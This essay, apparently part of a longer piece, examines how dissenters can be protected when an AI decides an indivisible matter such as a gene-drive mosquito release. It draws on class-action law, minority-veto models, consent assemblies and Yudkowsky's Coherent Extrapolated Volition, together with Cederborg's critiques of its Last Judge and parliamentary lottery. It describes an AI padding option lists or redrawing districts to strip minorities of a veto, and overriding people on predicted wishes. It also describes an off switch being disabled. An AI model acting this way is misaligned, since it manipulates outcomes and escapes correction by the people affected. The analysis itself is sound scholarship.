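The Supreme Court restricted this in 2011. A group of women had sued Wal-Mart for sex discrimination on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees, and lower courts had let them seek back pay under Rule 23(b)(2). All nine justices rejected this because the back pay was not incidental to the order the women wanted (SCOTUSblog, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*). The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action* describes the test as whether a single order would give relief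 to every class member. Carroll writes that the court made the "indivisible" nature of the remedy the key to this type of case (*Class Actions, Indivisibility, and Rule 23(b)(2)*, 2019).

Five justices went further and ruled that the women had not shown their claims had enough in common. After that decision, plaintiffs have to allege that class members suffered the same injury, according to *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a client note from the law firm Debevoise.

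The same principle would be useful for the mosquito release. Nobody can opt out of the insects, but the AI might also take blood samples, put traps in gardens and collect medical records to see whether the release works. A resident can refuse all of these without stopping the release. Under a rule like the one in *Dukes*, the AI could not impose them on the grounds that nobody can opt out of the release itself.

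### What a judge does instead

Class members who cannot leave rely on their representatives and the judge. Before a case can proceed, the judge must find that the named plaintiffs have claims typical of the class and will protect its interests fairly and adequately. The judge looks for conflicts of interest and checks that the lawyers are competent. Most class actions end in a settlement, which takes effect only if the judge holds a hearing and finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

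If representation is bad enough, a judgment can fail to bind the people it was supposed to cover. In *Shutts*, the Supreme Court relied on its 1940 decision in *Hansberry v. Lee*, which concerned a covenant that barred Black people from living in part of Chicago. Some owners had won an earlier case enforcing the covenant, supposedly on behalf of everyone in the neighbourhood. The Court held that this judgment did not bind people who wanted to resist the covenant, because they had no common interest with the owners who wanted to enforce it.

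By that standard, the 700,000 residents who want the mosquitoes cannot represent the 300,000 who do not. The objectors would need their own representative, with money for experts and the right to argue their case before a judge who could stop the release. Like a right to opt out, a hearing could expose a bad forecast, and the prospect of losing would give the AI's operators a reason to take objections seriously. But if the judge approved the release, every objector would still have to live with the new mosquitoes.

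Paid representation has weaknesses even in ordinary class actions. The Congressional Research Service notes that class lawyers usually get paid only if they win or settle, so they may accept a deal that is good for their fees but poor for their clients. The clients often have too little at stake to watch the lawyers closely. A paid representative for the mosquito objectors could have the opposite incentive and keep fighting after most objectors would have accepted a compromise.

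A judge also needs a law to apply. In a civil rights case, the plaintiffs have to show that the defendant broke the law, however many class members like or dislike what the defendant did. If the mosquito release were lawful, a judge could not stop it just because 300,000 people objected. A legislature would have to decide how much harm to a minority is too much, and it could also take the remedy away. *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (Adkins, 2026), a report for Congress, says that legislators could expand or limit people's ability to challenge government policies through class actions.

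A representative can reject a settlement, produce evidence that the AI did not have, or appeal on the objectors' behalf. If the AI instead predicted the objectors' arguments and put them to the judge itself, the process would be quicker than a contested hearing, and the AI might even make the arguments better than a lawyer would. But the objectors would lose these protections, even if the AI had predicted every argument correctly.

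### A veto for people who share an objection

A legislature could instead give minorities a veto and define exactly when they can use it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. Each person ranks a list of options and says which ones she approves of. A rule then sorts the options into those society consents to and those it blocks. The rule may let through all, some or none of the options, and somebody else later chooses among those that remain.

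The simplest rule is an approval threshold. Society consents to an option if a fixed share of people approve of it, perhaps 40% in some settings and 90% in others. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions of fairness and consistency, threshold rules are the only ones in which the result for each option doesn't depend on the others. But under a threshold, 30 people with mild and unrelated doubts count the same as 30 people who all consider an option the worst on the list.

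Their second rule, the Disapproval Veto Core, gives power to the united group. It builds on work from the early 1980s by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the following condition also holds:

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − (size of group / number of people)

Suppose 100 people consider ten options, and 20 of them disapprove of the same one. They can block it only if they all prefer more than 80% of the options to it. If all 20 rank it last, they all prefer the other nine options, or 90%, so they can block it. If all 20 rank it ninth, they can agree on at most eight better options, which is exactly 80%, so they can't block it.

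The veto is useless to a minority when the only options are to act or not to act. A group that wants to block one option can prefer only the other, which is 50% of the list, so the group must contain more than half of the people, which is enough to win an ordinary vote.

Dong and colleagues also propose an Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the group with the people who approve of the option instead of with everyone:

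size of group / number of people who approve > 1 − share of all options that every member prefers to it

This makes blocking easier. If everyone outside the group approves, the 20 people who rank an option ninth can block it as long as they agree on which option is last, because they equal 25% of the 80 who approve and need more than 20%. On a list of two, just over a third of the people can block. Any option that fewer than half of the people approve of also fails, so this rule includes a majority requirement.

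The table applies both rules to the region's million residents. It assumes that every objector ranks the gene drive last and that everyone else approves of it.

| Options on the list | Objectors needed under the Disapproval Veto Core | Objectors needed under the approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,001 | 333,334 |
| 3 | 333,334 | 250,001 |
| 4 | 250,001 | 200,001 |
| 10 | 100,001 | 90,910 |

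The 300,000 objectors can therefore block the gene drive under the first rule only if the list has at least four options. Suppose the options are the gene drive, mosquitoes that die out on their own, more bed nets, and no change. If the 700,000 supporters all disapprove of no change and rank it last, they can block that option too. That leaves the mosquitoes that die out on their own and the bed nets. These may be nobody's favourites, but each side prefers both to its own worst outcome.

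### Who writes the list?

An AI that wanted to release the gene drive could deny the 300,000 objectors a veto under either rule by listing only two options. It could also pad the list with near-copies. If three of ten options are slightly different gene drives, the objectors can block at most two of them under the Disapproval Veto Core, so at least one stays unblocked. Opponents could cheat too, by lengthening the list. With 100 options, 10,001 people who rank the gene drive last can block it for everyone.

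Unlike an approval threshold, a veto of this kind needs a separate rule about who may add options and when two options count as the same. If the law requires 75% approval, the 300,000 objectors can block the gene drive however many alternatives there are. Any other group of more than 250,000 can also block it, even if its members barely object. For a single yes-or-no decision, a high threshold protects dissenters more dependably, because nobody can weaken it by changing the list of options.

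Dong and colleagues also consider blocking an option because a clearly better one exists. They argue that if everyone approves of some option, society should not consent to one that some people reject. This is sensible when the options do the same job. But if every resident approved of more bed nets, the rule would block the gene drive even if it would save ten times as many lives.

### Tests of the veto on five datasets

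To see how often these problems arise, Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. Another came from nine surveys at real elections. The others covered kidney allocation, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and 600 computer-generated elections.

Simple majority approval often overrode a united minority. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers, it let through at least one option that a group could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. The same happened in 37 of the 60 kidney cases and 115 of the artificial elections, but in none of the election surveys or driving cases.

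The Disapproval Veto Core had the opposite fault of allowing options that hardly anyone wanted. In all nine election surveys, all 60 kidney cases and all 60 driving cases, it allowed at least one option that most people did not approve of. In the typical election survey, the least popular option it allowed had 4% approval. A veto for united minorities therefore cannot replace a requirement for majority approval.

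The approval-weighted rule avoided both faults in every case, as the researchers had proved it would. It also let through about as many options as simple majority approval did, so in these data the majority gave up very little for the added protection of minorities. However, the model assumes that people rank the options honestly, and someone who understood the rule could gain by pretending to hate an option that she merely disliked.

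### What happens to a veto when an AI predicts the votes?

In the kidney and driving data, researchers calculated which options people would approve of from the importance those people gave to particular features, such as those of the patients who might receive a kidney. The vetoes in these tests were therefore already based on predictions rather than on people's judgments of each option.

A prediction error is harmless in a study, but in a real decision it could remove a group's veto without anyone noticing. Suppose 120,000 of the million residents reject the gene drive and rank it last of ten options, while everyone else approves. Under the Disapproval Veto Core they can block it, because a veto takes only 100,001 people. If the AI wrongly predicts that one in five of them would approve, it counts only 96,000 opponents and the group loses its veto, even though predicted total approval is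 90.4% instead of 88%, a small error. As the simulated American elections showed, AI forecasts tend to be worst for small groups, which are the ones that most need a veto.

If an AI fills in everyone's rankings, a group's members lose their veto, even if the forecast is perfect. Dong and colleagues measure a group's protection by the share of options that its members can force the rule to block, whatever everyone else reports. Members who report nothing cannot force the rule to block anything. The AI may still block the options they would have blocked, but only while it predicts their rankings correctly and its operators leave the rule in place.

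Officials could restore some of this power by publishing the predictions and letting residents correct their own. The AI would then rely on predictions only for people who stayed silent. The 24,000 objectors it had counted as supporters could change their entries and recover the veto if enough of them found out in time, as the English patients did.

### Assemblies that consent for everyone

It may be unrealistic to expect a million residents to study ten ways of controlling malaria. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose that a small, randomly chosen group study the options and decide for everyone. They propose this for online privacy, where few people read the notices that ask them to accept tracking, and where one person's photographs or genetic data can reveal a good deal about others who never consented.

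A regulator or a company would ask for a "consent assembly" on a particular use of data. The organisers would invite thousands of people at random and choose about 30 to 200 of the volunteers so that the group resembles the population. The members would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, then discuss the proposal. They could accept it, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

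Nobody has tested this design. Kyi and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary assemblies. One lets websites use visitors' data to improve their pages but not to run advertising experiments, and the other refuses to let a company train an AI on people's old photographs. There is more evidence about the citizens' assemblies they based the idea on. A study they cite found that 90% of the policies such assemblies proposed had the support of more than 70% of members. But an assembly can soften or drop a proposal that divides it, so its members may not agree as often on a fixed choice between yes and no.

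The 75% requirement gives a minority some protection. Suppose the assembly's 100 members are chosen at random from a region where 30% of people oppose the gene drive, and nobody changes their mind. The chance that at least 75 members are in favour is about 16%, so the assembly would usually block the release. A small group has much less protection. If the people living closest to the release sites are 1% of the population, there is a 37% chance that the assembly includes none of them.

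Kyi and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, such as people who rely on accessibility features. They also want individuals to keep the right to opt out of an assembly's decisions, because the group's choice could otherwise crowd out personal choice.

The second remedy is unavailable for the mosquitoes, and the first may lead to a deadlock. If the general assembly votes yes and the assembly for people near the release sites votes no, the region is in much the same position as the Florida Keys after their two conflicting votes. A law would have to specify in advance whether the smaller assembly can stop the release or only delay it. An assembly can expose a mistaken forecast and set conditions that improve a proposal, but it protects dissenters from the outcome only if its decisions are binding. Governments can usually reject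 what citizens' assemblies recommend, though some must give reasons.

An AI could simulate the whole assembly in minutes. Kyi and colleagues oppose a related idea, "predictive consent", in which software predicts each user's privacy choices. They worry that it could be inaccurate, that it needs a lot of personal data, and that users would not know what it had inferred about them. A simulated assembly would have the same faults, and residents would not have learned anything or bargained over the conditions. It could still help organisers prepare, for instance by suggesting experts the real members might want to question.

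### Can the losing side come to accept the result?

"Losers' consent" is political scientists' term for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. It is not permission, since the decision has already gone against them. But a society in which losers never accepted decisions would be hard to live in, so it matters what makes acceptance more likely.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this with 181 American online workers. Each participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring decisions, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. The researchers then showed everyone a result that went against them, whichever way they had voted.

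The experiment tested two ways of making this easier to accept. About half of the participants first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that placed other participants along a line by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the display could click on a person to hear excerpts from that person's interview. The researchers assigned people to both, one or neither, so they could measure the effect of each.

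| | Saw the display | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Among people who had not taken the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a person's answer and the average) and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose less, by 0.34, and that increase could more easily be due to chance. The display did not measurably change anyone's support for the policies themselves, so people accepted the result more readily while still disagreeing with it.

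The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly when it went against them. If so, asking people for their views at length and then overruling them could provoke a stronger reaction than overruling them without asking, though the study was too small to settle this.

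The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Nobody's wages or job depended on the result. The researchers could not tell which part of the display had the effect, and they did not study people who won. They also measured acceptance within an hour or so, but people would have to live with the new mosquitoes for the rest of their lives.

More troubling for the use of AI, a selective picture of public opinion increased people's trust in a decision that nobody had made. The researchers staged the result and, legitimately for an experiment, showed each side a different set of participants to match it. Supporters of a higher minimum wage therefore saw a crowd that mostly opposed raising it. The positions shown were also predictions, which matched what people had said about 82% of the time.

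An AI could therefore win over the losing side even if its forecast was wrong. People who trust a decision have less reason to fight it, so a display like this one relieves the pressure that opting out would put on a decision-maker. That is welcome if the decision was fair, but if it was unfair, the display removes one of the few remaining signs that something has gone wrong. Some participants who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged.

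The display may still be valuable after a real vote, when anyone can check the count. One participant wanted more than a count, objecting that a majority's support was "not a reason" for a policy. People who lost the mosquito vote might also want to hear from a mother whose child had died of malaria, and to know why bed nets would not have been enough.

### Paying the people who lose

Even when everyone gets the same mosquitoes, the decision doesn't have to burden everyone equally. Governments already use money to shift burdens when they take land for a road. The owner cannot keep her house, but the United States Constitution entitles her to "just compensation", which usually means the market price. But someone who has lived there for 40 years may value the house far more than that.

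Compensation can also show how strongly people feel. Suppose each of the 700,000 supporters would pay up to $100 for the release, and each of the 300,000 objectors would need $150 to be no worse off. The supporters could cover the total of $45 million by paying about $64 each and still come out ahead. If each objector needed $300, the total would be $90 million, which is more than the $70 million the release is worth to its supporters. A vote would have the same result in both cases.

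Officials cannot rely on asking people what they would need, because people's answers would affect what they pay or receive. A supporter who claimed to object would avoid a $64 charge and collect $150. Predicting people's views could remove this incentive to lie, because nobody would have to answer. But it would also make errors worse for the people misjudged. An objector whom the AI mistook for a supporter would get the mosquitoes she opposes and be charged for them.

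It may be safer to have whoever carries out the release pay for harms that officials can observe, such as a beekeeper's lost income. The beekeeper would not have to prove what she thinks about gene drives, and the operators would have a financial reason to choose a less harmful method. A rise in claims would also show that the release was doing more damage than expected, but by then it would be too late to recall the insects.

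Compensation protects people from part of the loss, but only if money can make up for it. The 50,000 people who object on religious grounds to altering living creatures might regard a payment as a bribe, and no sum would make the release fit their beliefs.

### Letting districts decide separately

Another way to divide a decision is by area. Suppose the region has ten districts of 100,000 people. In three districts combined, 240,000 people oppose the mosquitoes and 60,000 want them. In the other seven combined, 60,000 oppose them and 640,000 want them. A single decision for the region goes against 300,000 people. If each district decides for itself, three refuse, and the decisions go against 120,000 people.

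Letting each district decide separately protects dissenters only if opinions differ from place to place. If 30% of one million people object and they are spread evenly, every district would approve and all 300,000 objectors would still be overruled. Objections often cluster by place, as opt-outs from data sharing did in England.

Whoever draws the boundaries can destroy this protection, just as the author of the list can destroy a minority's veto. An AI that knew where the objectors lived could draw ten districts with 30% of them in each. Using existing boundaries would be safer, as would letting a village that wants to refuse apply for its own zone. An AI's forecasts would probably be less reliable for a district than for the region, but a mistake would affect 100,000 people instead of a million, and a local vote is a fairly cheap way to check the forecast.

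None of this works for a gene drive, though it might for mosquitoes that die out without repeated releases. Whether a decision is indivisible therefore depends partly on the method, and an AI should not be free to choose a method that nobody can refuse and then use that as its reason for not letting anyone refuse. A legislature could require the AI to show that any method districts could refuse would fail. The three districts that refused the temporary mosquitoes could still accept them a year later, after seeing the results in neighboring districts.

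## How would an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated will treat dissenters?

A district can refuse the temporary mosquitoes only because neighbouring districts can go ahead without it. An AI that acted for all of humanity might leave dissenters with nowhere to go to avoid its decisions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

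Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is close to the most extreme version of acting on a predicted verdict. The mosquito AI predicts how a million people would answer one question today, whereas an AI built on CEV would predict what billions of people would want if they knew more and had reconsidered who they want to be. It would then use that prediction to shape humanity's future.

Nobody has built such an AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that in 2005 he might scrap the whole idea. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still treats CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence. But it says designers should attempt CEV only if they are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not with their first AI.

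### From one person's wish to humanity's

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would have asked for B if he had known.

Under CEV, the AI would not only correct people's factual mistakes but also work out what they would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred decides to kill a man he hates, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

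He uses three terms to describe how far an AI should trust such a forecast. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance he could not understand it.

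One woman who objects to the mosquito proposal might change her mind on learning that male mosquitoes do not bite, so predicting her support takes little extrapolation. Another might change her mind only after years of studying ecology and ethics. A vote held today would record both women as objectors. An AI following CEV might count both as supporters, though it should be much less sure about the second.

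Yudkowsky proposes giving more weight to strong, settled wishes rather than taking a majority vote, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If most of the 700,000 supporters barely care how officials control malaria, the 50,000 residents with a religious objection could outweigh many of them. But the AI would count the objectors' extrapolated wishes, so if it predicts that they would lose their faith after learning more, their present refusal may count for little.

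Yudkowsky would not let a human overrule a friend based on a prediction of what the friend would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky holds this because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. That makes sense if Fred's refusal matters only because human predictions are unreliable, but not if Fred is entitled to the final say over his own affairs, since a better prediction would not remove that right.

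### Is it easier to stop something than to start it?

The essay's most useful idea for dissenters is that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Spread, muddle and distance would all weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

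Under this rule, the AI would need strong, clear agreement before it released a gene drive, and a firm minority might be able to block the release. But supporters could argue that the AI would also be stopping something, namely malaria. Under Yudkowsky's test, the AI needs more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule out such a range. Many futures have no malaria, and far fewer have mosquitoes with this particular gene. The test therefore seems to favour the objectors, while leaving the AI free to fight malaria in ways that fewer people reject.

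Yudkowsky began to doubt the rule within days. He worried that it would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because people required to compromise over new rules would also have to compromise over dropping that requirement. He wanted a big enough win to be able to rewrite the system entirely. He therefore decided to leave the rule out of the starting design unless it could be included without this effect. Dissenters might then have the rule's protection only if extrapolated humanity chose to grant it.

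### Limits on scope and one-way steps

Yudkowsky also thought that the AI should choose a few background rules, which would work like laws of nature, and leave the details of people's lives alone. One existing rule of this kind is that people age and die. Anyone should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time. But he took the restriction to background rules out of the starting design too, because it was a guess, and a wrong guess might be hard to remove later. Without it, the design doesn't limit which subjects the AI can act on. Humanity's extrapolated will could produce a constitution, another superintelligence or something else.

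The need for agreement still places some limits on an AI following CEV. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave their pizzas alone. This limit is weaker than the one in British donation law because it protects a subject only until the AI predicts enough agreement about it. The law excludes face transplants from presumed consent regardless of what anyone predicts.

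Yudkowsky is more careful about reversibility. He says the starting design should not already have taken irreversible steps. Where humanity's choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole forecast is too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. If the AI predicts that people would later be horrified by a change, it should alter its plans now.

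These precautions deal with uncertainty, but dissent can be predictable. If the AI knows exactly which residents would still reject the gene drive after full reflection, their refusals add no uncertainty. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might have a good enough forecast to act on if it were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. Of the six billion people alive when he wrote, between 1.08 and 1.32 billion would not agree.

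Launching the AI would itself be irreversible. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers must at some point make their last decision and give up any special role. He also guesses that the system's successor would include a bill of rights, which might bind people forever, even if they later changed their minds.

### Why not follow each person's wishes separately?

An AI could instead extrapolate each person's wishes and give everyone control over their own life. Yudkowsky accepts this as a possible final arrangement but rejects it as a starting point. He argues that a collective system can later decide to hand control to individuals. If designers start with individual control, nobody can later revise the rules about who counts as an individual and how people's wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

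One of Yudkowsky's examples is a six-month-old baby who has no wish to become an adult human, although her parents want that for her. An AI that followed only her extrapolated wishes might turn her into something her parents would not recognise. Yudkowsky would rather let the rest of humanity overrule her, though he admits that a later civilisation might condemn him for it.

The example of the baby shows that somebody has to decide who can hold a right to opt out, but it doesn't follow that adults should lose theirs until a majority gives it back. A collective system can also remove that right permanently. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, who would then have no way to challenge the decision. He objects to individual control because a majority could not take it back, but that protection is much of what makes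 a right to opt out worth having.

Christian Rovner, who asked Yudkowsky about the essay, worried that CEV could coerce people. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but replied that writing a bill of rights into the starting design would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A minority's belief in an inalienable right would therefore protect that minority only if enough of extrapolated humanity shared the belief.

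His argument is stronger for decisions that must have the same outcome for everyone they affect. If one resident wants the old mosquitoes and her neighbour wants the new ones, an AI cannot follow both wishes, even if it gives each of them complete control over their own life. It needs a rule for resolving such conflicts, and whoever writes that rule decides for both of them.

People who disagreed with the AI would get little explanation. Yudkowsky says that CEV would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. But he guesses that it would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they need to work out their own philosophies. He expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, if a resident says no and the AI predicts that her wiser self would say yes,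 her refusal may look like evidence that she is not ready to vote.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main outside check is a "Last Judge", a single person the programmers could appoint to look at the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it. The judge would be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, but could not ask for changes, since anyone who could revise the outcome would be choosing humanity's future. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the finished design would need such a judge.

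Even a power to say no can become a power to choose if people use it often enough. Designers who reject one outcome, alter the system and look again are selecting among futures. Yudkowsky measures this influence in bits, and a free choice among *n* outcomes is worth log₂ *n* of them:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6

log₂ 16 = 4

He would allow about three tries but would be extremely reluctant to allow 16. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing about the future they might have had.

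A judge might also reject a good future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, but does not settle the question. He is sure that any good future would contain something that horrifies people today, but they could also be horrified because the future is bad.

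The judge would be little help to most dissenters. Suppose the AI predicts a future in which every disease is cured but 1% of people are treated cruelly. The judge cannot ask for a version that treats them better, so she can protect them only by rejecting the whole future, including the cures.

Arbital describes a further check for the people who build the AI. Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would allow people to create artificial minds and keep them as slaves, which the builders would hate. The AI would first work out what everyone would want, then check whether the builders could accept it, judging by their extrapolated volitions. If not, it would try again, leaving out any wishes that people would pursue with no concern for others if they had the power. If the builders could not accept the second result either, the AI would shut down.

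This gives one minority a veto, but a farmer living next to the new mosquitoes would have no say in it unless she had contributed to the project. The review is also not independent, because the builders designed the system and the AI would extrapolate their answer in much the same way as everyone else's. Both forecasts could therefore contain the same mistake.

### How 1% of people could threaten everyone else

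Some disagreements would survive extrapolation, so the AI would need a way to settle them. Arbital borrows a parliamentary model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it for weighing conflicting ethical theories. In the version for CEV, delegates represent everyone's extrapolated wishes and negotiate over what the AI will do. People who care intensely about one issue can spend most of their influence on it. A small group of vegans could therefore protect animals, as long as most other people had no strong wish to hurt animals.

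The delegates have to negotiate as if one randomly drawn ballot would decide the vote. This lottery never takes place, but negotiating as if it would gives minorities bargaining power. Suppose the mosquito supporters value the gene drive at 10, temporary mosquitoes at 8 and no change at 0, while the objectors value them at 0, 6 and 10. With 70% of the ballots, the supporters can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the lottery, and the objectors can expect 0.3 × 10 = 3. Both sides do better with the temporary mosquitoes, so their delegates agree on those. Under majority rule, the supporters would have no reason to compromise.

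Thomas Cederborg (2023) found in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this arrangement rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a small number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. The table gives invented values for a population that is 1% fanatics.

| Outcome | Value to a fanatic | Value to anyone else |
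|---|---|---|
| A good future | 0 | 1 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | 10 | −5 |
| The worst punishment the AI can devise | 100 | −1,000 |

If the delegates reach no deal, they expect a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the worst punishment. For everyone except the fanatics, that is worth:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

It is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the fanatics. The lesser punishment is better for both sides, since it is worth −5 to the victims and 10 to the fanatics. All the delegates therefore vote for it, including the 99% who represent the victims.

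The worse the punishment the fanatics want, the worse the deal everyone else will accept. In Cederborg's example, even the lesser punishment involves creating 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic to care about and torturing them for 10¹⁵ years. Ordinary minority vetoes are much safer, since they let a group block an option but not threaten to impose one.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023; the parliamentary version had been public since 2016. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would rather give up the entire future than take part. He called this more than enough reason to abandon the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough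 to implement CEV.

Cederborg's argument requires only that a few people still want to hurt others after extrapolation. A defender of CEV could argue that no such people would remain. Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel out, because people hate different groups, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up, and he thinks that learning more facts would end some disagreements. But he also took seriously the possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish. A reviewer of Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem does not depend on eternal torture, since five people sharing out cake could end up with a worse result if one of them were a sadist.

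Removing the lottery does not solve the original problem. Cederborg warns that without the lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### When the judge approves a bad future

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (Cederborg, 2023) explains how even a working Last Judge could let the fanatics' deal through. The judge it considers is an extrapolated version of a real person, who might therefore understand the outcome better than any present-day human could.

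Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. They produce a very intelligent mind that knows it is not based on a human and is uncomfortable vetoing anything humans have started. This mind sees that the AI's goal rests on a mistake but approves the launch anyway. The real Steve does not object, because he cannot see the mistake. The AI has no reason to object either, since the mistaken definitions are part of its goal.

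An ordinary human judge would avoid this failure, but she might not understand the future she was judging, or might reject it out of prejudice, like the Americans of 1800. Extrapolating her could make her wiser, but her judgment would then depend on the same kind of process she was supposed to check.

Cederborg also describes simpler failures. The off switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. A careful team might disable it after several vetoes, believing it to be faulty and fearing that a rival was about to launch something worse. A judge who caught only technical faults could make things worse for ordinary people by helping the designers build an AI with a bad goal. He does not oppose having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes every crash harmless.

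### A say over other people's wishes about you

Cederborg proposes to fix the parliament by giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In one version, the AI may take a preference about someone into account only if it counts as concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI doing so.

This removes the fanatics' threat. The AI ignores their wish to punish Steve because it does not come from concern for his well-being and he would not approve of it. If the fanatics' next choice is worth 0 to everyone else, the lottery's value to each intended victim rises from −9.01 to 0.99. The victims' delegates no longer have reason to accept a punishment.

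Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for a safe design but not sufficient. He also argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give Steve this influence, because billions of other people will always dominate the choice of which preferences about him the AI adopts. If he is right, no version of CEV is safe. Extrapolated humanity could adopt Cederborg's rule, but the rule would protect Steve only as long as humanity kept choosing it.

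In personal matters, the rule almost lets people opt out. If Steve's neighbours want the AI to convert him to their religion because his disbelief offends them, he can keep their wish out of its calculations. But the rule makes a large exception for wishes that come from concern for someone's well-being, so the AI could count the wish of relatives who want a Christian Scientist to have a blood transfusion she would refuse. The AI must also predict whether someone "would approve". If it misjudges Steve, or relies on a wiser version of him that he would not recognise, he loses this control without ever having used it.

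For an indivisible decision such as the mosquito release, the result depends on how the AI describes people's wishes. If a mother wants the release so that her own children do not catch malaria, her wish is about her children. The AI can therefore count it without consulting Steve, even though he gets the new mosquitoes too. If she also wants Steve to be safe from malaria, that is concern for his well-being, and he still cannot stop the AI from counting it.

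Suppose instead that she wants everyone in the region, including Steve, to live with the new mosquitoes. Steve or any other objector could then exclude her wish. But Steve's wish that nobody should have the new mosquitoes also refers to her, so she could exclude his. The AI would have to ignore both wishes and still decide whether to release the mosquitoes.

Cederborg's rule therefore improves Steve's bargaining position but doesn't let him opt out of an indivisible decision. Nobody can threaten him into accepting something terrible, and under the parliamentary model he can use much of his influence on the mosquitoes. He may win a compromise, such as temporary insects. If no compromise is possible, he has to live with whatever the AI does.

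Someone's bargaining position can also depend on how much trouble they could cause. A commenter on the Arbital page suggests giving each person enough influence to remove any incentive to fight the project, and notes that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter's approach might prevent conflict, but a farmer who could do nothing to obstruct the AI would get very little influence.

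### Would anyone build such an AI?

Cederborg returned to the subject in January 2025 with *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. An alignment target is the goal that designers try to give an AI. One reader replied that the first AIs as capable as humans would probably not follow the will of any group. The reader argued that designers would find it easier to build an AI that follows instructions or accepts correction, and would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's.

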